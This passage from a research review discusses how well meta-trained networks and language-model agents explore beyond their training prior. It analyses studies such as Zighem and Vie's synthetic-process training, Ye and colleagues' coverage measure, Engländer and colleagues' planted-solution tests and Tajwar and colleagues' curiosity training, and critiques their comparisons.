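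A Bayes-optimal agent is less sensitive to a wrong prior. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, replacing one prior with the other changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most D · H, where D is the distance between the priors and H is the number of steps. The agent's policy is the best one under the wrong prior, so under the correct prior its expected total reward is at most 2D · H below that of the best policy. With a distance of 0.01, this bound is 0.2 over 10 steps and 2 over 100. The argument doesn't apply to Thompson sampling, which does not choose the policy with the highest expected reward.

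Even this smaller bound can be far too pessimistic, because total variation distance ignores how similar two tasks are. If one prior assigns probability 1 to a drug curing 50% of patients and another assigns probability 1 to it curing 50.1%, the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though a doctor would lose almost nothing by using the wrong one.

Which part of a prior is wrong can matter as much as how far the prior is from the correct one. In one simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues gave agents ten steps and six options. The options formed two groups of three, with similar average rewards within each group. An agent that learned from earlier tasks how good each option tends to be did better than one that kept a wrong prior. An agent that also learned which options resemble each other did much better than both, and after 5,000 exploratory tasks it came close to an agent that started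 with the correct prior.

Learning how options are related takes many tasks. In the theorems, the number of training tasks needed grows with roughly the square of the number of options when the options are independent, and with the fourth power when they may be related. Ten times as many options would require about 100 times as many tasks in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second. This makes a broad prior hard to learn in practice, since much of the efficiency of exploration comes from resemblances between options.

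Experiments with trained transformers also show losses from a mismatch between training and test problems. Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, found that a decision-pretrained transformer lost more reward as they made the rewards in the test problems noisier. They then added to the training objective a curiosity term that favours options whose average reward a second network predicts badly. With this term, losses rose more slowly, especially when the training records came from players that mostly chose well and so explored little. The advantage faded at the highest noise levels. The curiosity term depends on errors in predicting reward, and computing it exactly requires the true average rewards of the training problems, so a designer could not add it without regard to reward.

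Ordinary meta-training also gives a network no special response to unfamiliar situations. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, point out that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew how uncertain it was. In their alternative, the agent receives advice from several networks, which tend to disagree when a situation is new. During training, the agent learns how to respond to this disagreement. It might learn to investigate unfamiliar situations or to avoid them, depending on which response earned more reward.

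### Training on synthetic decision processes

A designer who wants a broad prior can generate the training tasks instead of collecting them. Zighem and Vie (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat designing this prior as a main objective. They trained a network entirely on random decision processes.

The tasks have 2 to 32 states and 2 to 4 actions. Some have a hidden layout, such as a chain, grid or mesh, in which actions usually lead to nearby states, and others have random connections. The result of an action can be nearly certain or very uncertain. On average, about two-thirds of state-action pairs bring no reward, and the rest bring rewards or penalties of random size.

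The network receives a table instead of the full history of its actions. The table lists how often the agent has tried each action in each state, the average reward, and how often each next state followed. For a process with a finite number of observable states, this table contains everything in the history that matters.

The researchers tested the network on three grids that were not used in training. They counted the episodes it needed before its policy stayed close to optimal for eight episodes in a row. The table compares its median over 12 runs with the results of two standard algorithms, UCB-VI and Q-learning. UCB-VI adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and Q-learning explores mainly through occasional random actions.

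| Test task | Number of states | Trained network | UCB-VI | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid | 9 | 6 | 16 | 469 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 25 | 6 | 53 | 1,205 |
| Frozen Lake | 16 | 27 | 46 | 1,014 |

The network needed far fewer episodes than the standard algorithms on the first two grids and somewhat fewer on Frozen Lake, where the agent sometimes slips. But grids were one of the layouts used in training, and all three tests have a number of states that was common there. The standard algorithms start with no knowledge of such environments. The comparison therefore shows how much a suitable prior can help, but it doesn't show that the network would explore well in a different kind of environment.

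The tests do require some generalisation. The training prior draws each reward separately, so it gives zero probability to any particular grid with one goal and an identical penalty for every other step. Its total variation distance from a prior that puts all its probability on that grid is therefore 1, and bounds based on that distance could not have predicted the network's success.

It is less clear that the network learned to explore. Zighem and Vie trained it to find the best policy from a given table, not to decide what to learn next, and they note that the best exploration strategy may be quite different from that policy. During the tests, the agent explored because it sampled its actions from the network's probabilities, with a degree of randomness set by hand. This resembles Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step.

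The network also has limits. On Frozen Lake its policy settled slightly below the optimum, so it would never have met a stricter standard for success. Its performance fell sharply when the number of planning rounds differed much from the 20 used in training. It cannot predict what an unvisited cell is like from the cells around it, because its input contains no information about location until the agent has moved between them. Zighem and Vie expect a network trained on about 50 states to have difficulty with 500, since larger environments differ in more than size. They leave open how well the method would work with a prior that does not fit the task.

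### Tests further from the training tasks

A network can do well on an unfamiliar task without having learned a general way to explore. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained a transformer to copy the updates of SARSA, a standard algorithm that revises its estimates of how good each action is. The training problems were random, had nine states each, and included no grids. They then fixed the transformer's weights and had it learn to cross a small grid with a cliff in the middle. After 100 updates, its policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, compared with 4.50 for the best possible policy and 53 for random moves.

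SARSA also took 4.56 steps, so the transformer had learned an update rule that works beyond its training tasks. But it had not learned how to explore, because Liang and Lai had chosen the exploration rule in advance. In both training and testing, the agent took a random action one time in ten.

Other networks have to learn on their own what to do in an unfamiliar task. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent with a neural memory that keeps adapting during a test. On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, its success rate on task families absent from training was up to about 40 percentage points higher than that of other methods. Part of this gain may come from movements that the families share, such as reaching for an object. The agent's internal representations of the new tasks also lay close to those of related training tasks, as one would expect if the training families partly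 covered the new ones. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* goes further by training a language model on some games, such as Minesweeper, and testing it on quite different ones, though language-model agents also bring knowledge from their earlier training on text.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) tested the effects of training on more varied tasks, using generated environments whose layouts and task structure could be varied separately. Greater diversity improved transfer from one distribution of tasks to another. When agents then had to learn a series of new distributions, a small amount of diversity in training helped them, but a large amount made learning harder. This may be a problem with how the networks continue to learn rather than how they explore. Still, the result is evidence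 against the assumption that adding tasks will steadily bring an agent closer to a general learner.

Beck and colleagues describe meta-learning as a trade-off in which an agent learns faster on tasks like those in training but may generalise less well to others. A designer can reduce this problem by adding more kinds of task, but the agent then has more possibilities to consider and will usually need more observations to tell which task it is in.

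### Telling a general drive from a wide prior

Good performance on new tasks could mean either that the agent has a disposition to seek information that works beyond its training distribution, or that the distribution was wide enough to include something close to the test. Comparing the agent's behavior with the prior its training tasks provided is more useful than asking whether it behaves as if it had any prior, since by Wald's theorem almost any sensible policy does.

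Suppose a network trains on towns where 10% of noodle bars are good, with a discount factor of 0.9. The Bayes-optimal policy for these towns is to try the bar if the canteen is worth less than 0.526. Researchers then change how often noodle bars are good, or how much the canteen is worth, and see what the network does on its first day in a new town. The table shows what three possible agents would choose, including one that knows the new rate.

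| Test towns | Agent that keeps its training prior | Agent that knows the new rate | Agent with a strong drive to try new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of bars are good, canteen worth 0.4 | Tries the bar | Stays at the canteen | Tries the bar |
| 10% of bars are good, canteen worth 0.6 | Stays at the canteen | Stays at the canteen | Tries the bar |
| 30% of bars are good, canteen worth 0.6 | Stays at the canteen | Tries the bar | Tries the bar |

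An agent with a strong drive would look like an excellent explorer if it were tested only in the towns in the last row. Testing it in the other two rows' towns would show that it tries new places even when the visit is not worth the lunch it gives up. The first row would also expose an agent that keeps its training prior when the facts have changed. A network that had clues to the new rate and chose like the agent in the middle column would have learned to adjust its exploration to a new kind of town, which is more useful than either a strong drive or a fixed prior.

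Such a test needs tasks that differ from those in training and are simple enough to have a known Bayes-optimal policy. Mikulik and colleagues compared their networks with a known Bayes-optimal policy, but on the training distribution. Zighem and Vie used new grids, but compared the network with other algorithms and with a player that already knew the grid, rather than with the Bayes-optimal policy for the training prior.

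Researchers could also change how the network can get information. They could train a network on tasks where it learns about options only by trying them, then test it on a problem that includes a map like the one the Gittins index undervalues. If the network consulted the map when this was worth the delay, and ignored an equally detailed map of something irrelevant, a prior over success rates alone could not explain its behaviour. The training tasks would have to contain nothing like the map, because otherwise the network might simply have learned to look at maps.

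## Tests of exploration in language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a record of what has happened so far, writes its next action as text, and then reads the result. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of human writing, including repair manuals, game walkthroughs, lab reports and arguments about why a program won't run. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning on many tasks. This training gives the agent a task prior that nobody wrote, and it is far broader than the one a designer writes for a small network trained on bandits or grids. No other agents have had training that covers so many kinds of task, so language-model agents are the closest existing examples of agents with a very broad training prior.

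In practice, nobody can write this prior down. The training text doesn't specify a set of tasks with a probability, dynamics and a reward function for each. A story about keys that turned up in the fridge is weak evidence about where people lose keys, but it doesn't establish how likely an agent is to face a search for keys. Developers also publish little about the tasks they use in later training, and one sentence in a prompt can change a model's predictions about its task. Researchers could try to infer a prior from an agent's choices, but they would need to observe its choices in a vast number of situations. Wald's theorem also guarantees an implied prior only for undominated policies, and an agent that repeats a question after getting the answer probably has a dominated policy.

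Researchers therefore can't compare such an agent with the Bayes-optimal policy for its own prior. They either build a known prior into the test or measure something other than optimality.

### Questions with a known prior

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, built a known prior into a version of Twenty Questions. The hidden item is equally likely to be any item in a table, and the model may ask about one listed attribute at a time, such as whether a place is coastal. If C is the set of items that are still possible, the average number of further questions that an ideal player needs is

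Cost(C) = min over questions of { 1 + Σ (|Cᵣ| / |C|) · Cost(Cᵣ) }, summing over the possible answers r

where Cᵣ is the part of C that fits answer r, and the cost is zero once a single item remains. With 100 items and yes-or-no questions that could divide them in any way, the ideal player needs 6.72 questions on average.

The researchers tested seven models from around 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tables of 25 to 300 items. The models narrowed the possibilities steadily but asked more questions than the ideal player. They had no tools, so they may have asked some of the extra questions because they lost track of the remaining items. The printed prompts also list the attributes but not each item's values, which the ideal player knew.

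This game rewards only identifying the item, so every fact that separates the remaining items is useful. In another experiment by Dutta and colleagues, a program could ask about the tone, length and format that a customer wanted before GPT-4o (2024) wrote a product description. An automatic checker tested length and format but not tone, so the answer to a question about tone could not affect the score, even though it removed as much uncertainty as the other answers. The researchers gave tone a quarter of the weight of format and allowed at most two questions. The checker passed 9 of 24 descriptions, compared with 1 of 24 when the program asked nothing. But the researchers already knew roughly what the checker rewarded when they set the weights.

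### Exploring without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, published in May, measured how much an agent finds when it has no task at all. For each environment they drew up a list of M checkpoints, which are places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover. Coverage is the share of the list that the agent finds:

coverage = (number of checkpoints found) / M

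A program matches text to determine whether the agent has found a checkpoint. For example, an object counts as found when it appears in the response to an interaction or examination.

The tests used three text environments. ALFWorld simulates household chores, ScienceWorld simulates simple experiments, and in TextCraft the agent makes items from hidden recipes. Each agent was told to learn as much as it could in up to 100 steps. It then wrote a summary for a second model, which attempted real tasks in the same environment. The second model was always Qwen3-4B, so differences in its success came from the summaries.

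| Explorer (year of release) | Extra training | Average coverage | Change in the second model's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | None | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | Tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | None | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | Tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | None | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | None | 49.3% | +2.0 |
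| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | None | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Reinforcement learning on tasks reduced the coverage of both small models. Qwen2.5-7B also stopped much sooner, after about 12 steps in ALFWorld compared with 37 before training. This is partly understandable, because training had rewarded only finishing a task. For an agent that expects no task to follow, the value of information is zero, and stopping at once is as good as any other action. The instruction to explore should have overridden this, so the result may be partly a failure to follow instructions.

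The small negative changes in the last column are hard to tell from zero. ALFWorld has 274 test problems, and with a success rate of about 31%, chance would typically move the result by nearly 3 points. The gain from Claude Opus 4.5 is much clearer. The model covered most of the checkpoints without any exploration training from the researchers, which is some of the best evidence that broad training can produce broad exploration. However, nobody outside its developer, Anthropic, knows how closely its training tasks resembled these environments.

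Ye and colleagues then trained the small models to explore, using coverage as the reward. In their main version, the models explored freely in one attempt out of six and worked on tasks in the rest. The next table shows Qwen3-4B's average success across the three environments when it used its own exploration instead of another model's.

| Training | Success when it starts the task at once | Success when it explores first |
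|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training more than doubled success on tasks left out of training. However, the model practised in the same three environments, and many checkpoints were actions that the tasks require, so it could have learned how to open a drawer, for example, without learning how to explore a new environment. In failed runs, 25% of the agent's actions were repeats after mixed training, compared with 63% after training on tasks alone.

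In ALFWorld, the agent with mixed training had higher coverage than the task-trained agent at every step limit tested, and its summaries helped the second model more. In one bedroom, the mixed-training agent found 87% of the checkpoints in 49 steps, while the task-trained agent stopped after one step and found none. With only 10 steps of exploration, both agents' summaries made the second model do worse. Exploring first also lowered success, from 79.5% to 73.2%, when exploration training was increased to five exploration attempts for every task attempt.

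The 100 steps of exploration carried no penalty, like the robot chef's initial practice. A Bayes-optimal agent might explore far less if it were penalized for each step.

### What a measure of exploration counts

Coverage depends on what its designers choose to list, so it is less independent of reward than it looks. The procedure for building the list includes a relevance filter. In ALFWorld the listed objects are the items and containers that matter for the tasks, and in TextCraft the list comes from the recipes. An agent gets no credit for discovering anything else. Every checkpoint also has the same weight, even though some may be essential to far more tasks than others. The list therefore reflects assumptions about what is worth finding, much as a prior over rewards would. High coverage is stronger evidence of good exploration for household chores or crafting than for an unrelated goal.

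*Clearing the Fog*, published in August 2026, ties its measure directly to the task instead. If E is the amount of exploration in a run and R is the task reward, *Clearing the Fog* (2026) counts R · E as effective exploration and (1 − R) · E as wasted. The net score is the difference:

R · E − (1 − R) · E = (2R − 1) · E

When R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score counts all exploration in a successful run as useful and all exploration in a failed run as waste. It therefore doesn't measure the value of information, since an agent that searched sensibly and then dropped the mug would score badly, while one that wandered before a lucky success would score well.

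### Finding information and using it

An agent can also find something useful and then ignore it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026) by planting complete solutions in three sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench has varied command-line jobs, SWE-Bench has repairs to real software, and AppWorld has everyday chores in simulated apps. In the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command described as returning the complete solution.

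The researchers measured separately how often the solution appeared in the agent's record and how often the agent then tried to read or run it. They tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning, all from 2025. On Terminal-Bench, the agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. On SWE-Bench, they found it in 53% to 98% and used it in 6% to 17%. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the description in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

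The file's name made little difference to how often the agent opened it. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs, and in 7.0% when the name described it as the solution to this specific task and the file to read first.

Opening the file would usually have been worth the effort. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of tasks without a planted solution and 81.7% when told to run one. Even if the model had thought the file had only a 5% chance of being genuine, opening it would have raised its expected success by nearly 2 percentage points and taken only a command or two.

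The agents may have left the file alone because their training discouraged cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning of agents that found a solution and didn't use it. The model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and few in which one preferred to work independently. Most of the reasoning never mentioned the solution or mentioned it in passing. Written reasoning may omit some of what drives a choice, so this doesn't fully rule out the effect of training. Stronger evidence against it is that a prompt to investigate every file raised use of the solution from 23% to 37%, and raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solution, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

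Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high also increased its use of the planted solution on Terminal-Bench, from 11% of runs to 37%. Changing the randomness of its outputs made almost no difference. Adding a file-editing tool to one agent program raised success on the original SWE-Bench from 5.8% to 50.8%, while use of planted solutions fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. This result conflicts with the researchers' argument that whatever makes agents more curious also makes them better at their tasks.

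### Does curiosity transfer between domains?

To test whether this kind of curiosity carries over, Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on three sets of examples, each with about 20,000 turns. One set contained command-line jobs like those in Terminal-Bench, one came from AppWorld's training tasks, and one contained software repairs. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which the agent used the solution, divided by the share in which it found the solution.

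| Test | Fine-tuning examples | Found the solution | Used it | Used it, among runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 80% | 50% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | 65% | 41% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repairs | 73% | 48% | 65% |
| AppWorld | Command-line jobs | 91% | 6% | 7% |
| AppWorld | AppWorld | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| SWE-Bench | Command-line jobs | 94% | 15% | 16% |
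| SWE-Bench | Software repairs | 93% | 21% | 23% |

The researchers conclude that curiosity does not transfer across domains, because the agents trained on command-line jobs and on software repairs each used the solution more often in their own domain. The evidence is thin. On Terminal-Bench the gap is 50.3% to 47.5%, and it disappears among runs that found the solution, so it reflects where the agents looked rather than how they reacted to what they found. On SWE-Bench the agents did react differently, but that result comes from a single training run of each kind.

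On AppWorld, the agent trained on command-line jobs even used the solution more often than the one trained on AppWorld itself. It solved fewer tasks on the first attempt (34.5% compared with 44.2%) but slightly more within ten attempts. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to the greater breadth of the command-line jobs, since AppWorld's tasks cover only a narrow part of their range. They also tried three ways of fine-tuning an agent to notice unexpected information, and none worked.

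### Gains on held-out tasks

Two earlier studies found that training on some tasks did improve performance on others. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of text tasks, including Twenty Questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit problem. They had Llama 3.1 8B (2024) attempt each task many times, then fine-tuned it to prefer its quickest successful attempt over a worse one. To test transfer, they trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth.

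In the bandit problem, the agent presses buttons 20 times and then names the one that gives a reward most often. Its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% after training on the other nine groups. Performance also improved on several other held-out groups, but the gain on Mastermind, a code-breaking game, was minimal. On a standard bandit problem, where every reward counts toward the score, the trained model's advantage over the untrained one faded as the number of options grew.

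The bandit result is a substantial gain from a low starting point. One button gives a reward 60% to 70% of the time, and each of the others does so at most 30% to 40% of the time. If there are five buttons, as in the printed example, pressing each one four times and choosing the one that gave the most rewards would succeed about 76% of the time. Part of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better exploration, since an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure and several of the other groups used a similar format.

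The held-out rewards were fairly similar to the training rewards. The topics and rules changed, but in most groups the agent succeeds by uncovering something hidden within a limited number of turns. Tajwar and colleagues chose all ten groups because they require information gathering, so a strong drive to ask questions would help in most of them. The researchers do not claim to have built a drive independent of reward. They define curiosity as gathering only the information needed for the task, and the training favours attempts that finish in fewer turns.

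*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a method called LaMer, which gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection that it can read on the next attempt. Training credits each action with the reward from its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward from the next attempt and 0.36 times the reward from the one after. Actions in a failed first attempt can therefore still earn credit if they reveal how to succeed on the second.

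The agents, based on Qwen3-4B (2025), behaved as this incentive would suggest. In the game MineSweeper, LaMer solved 44.1% of boards on the first attempt, compared with 52.0% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Within three attempts, it solved 74.4%, compared with 55.1%.

For the transfer test, the researchers trained on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld and held out two. When the task was to cool an object and put it somewhere, LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the task was to place two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. The held-out chores were close to the training chores, which included heating an object and putting it somewhere. LaMer's advantage was also about as large on cleaning, a training chore, as on cooling, so it may simply have become better at ALFWorld in general. Jiang and colleagues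 limit their claim to harder environments of the same kind or fairly similar domains.

Yang, Xu and colleagues extended the idea to settings with several agents in *MAGE* (March 2026) and found strong generalisation to opponents absent from training. A new opponent changes how the environment responds, but the criterion for winning presumably stays the same.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because each study asked something different of a different model.

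| Study | Model | Measure | Compared with | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Coverage and task success | The untrained and task-trained model | Other problems in the same environments |
| Engländer and colleagues | Command A Reasoning | Use of a planted solution | An agent trained in the test's own domain | A different set of computer tasks |
| Tajwar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Task success | The untrained model | A different text game |
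| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Task success | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Different chores in the same simulated homes |

The choice of comparison probably matters most. An agent can do better after training than before and still do worse than an agent trained in the test's own domain. A study making the first comparison would report transfer, while one making the second would report a lack of it. Engländer and colleagues compare fine-tuned agents with each other, so their tables don't show whether fine-tuning made Command A Reasoning more or less curious.

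The tasks also require different abilities. In Twenty Questions, the agent knows it lacks a fact and asks for it. A planted solution helps only an agent that notices something it wasn't looking for. Training on games in which every answer responds to a question may not improve that ability.

None of the four studies runs the most direct test of a reward-general drive, which would be to change the reward in a fixed environment and check whether the agent looks for different things. A kitchen where the agent must sometimes cook and sometimes dust the picture frames would be enough for this test.

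### Tests from autumn 2026

Most of the agents above use small or older models. Newer evaluations published from September to November 2026, several of which tested frontier systems, still found weaknesses in exploration.

*RoboQuest* (October 2026) gave five frontier multimodal agents control of a robot that had to find hidden objects, investigate properties it could not see and work out what unfamiliar tools do. When the researchers supplied the hidden information, the agents could carry out most of the required actions. On the full tasks, however, they often made decisions before they had seen the evidence they needed. They also rarely prevented or repaired the mess they made while exploring. Theories that assume a reset after every episode do not account for this mess.

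In *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), people tried more varied strategies than agents did over repeated plays of an unfamiliar game, and agents more often reused what had already worked. The paper recommends that agents test new strategies even when the current one scores well. Whether that is good advice depends on how many plays remain and how likely a better strategy is, as in the example of the newcomer with a decent canteen.

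An agent may also intend to explore without knowing how. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, but the strength of their stated intention had no detectable correlation with how new or rare their choices were. When the researchers gave a model a tool that estimates uncertainty, the correlations became positive. This suggests that the models were poor at estimating their own uncertainty, although a new or rare choice is not always informative.

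*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper from November 2026, argues that current agents explore only by varying how they sample from a fixed distribution. It would reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that keep a predictive model of their surroundings, improve it through interaction and use it to choose actions. Tests of behaviour can't easily show whether an agent meets this standard, because it concerns the agent's internal workings. A language model's predictions do change as its record of interactions grows, even if it has no separate model of the world.

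*ExplorationBench* (September 2026) comes closest to a test outside the training prior. It tested ten frontier systems in two invented worlds whose rules they had to discover. In one condition, each system chose its own experiments. In another, every system received the results of the same fixed series of experiments, and a third supplied the complete rules. Comparing these conditions can show whether a system fails because it runs the wrong experiments, draws the wrong conclusions or doesn't apply what it knows. The systems did not reliably learn unfamiliar rules, and they did not always use the rules they had found.
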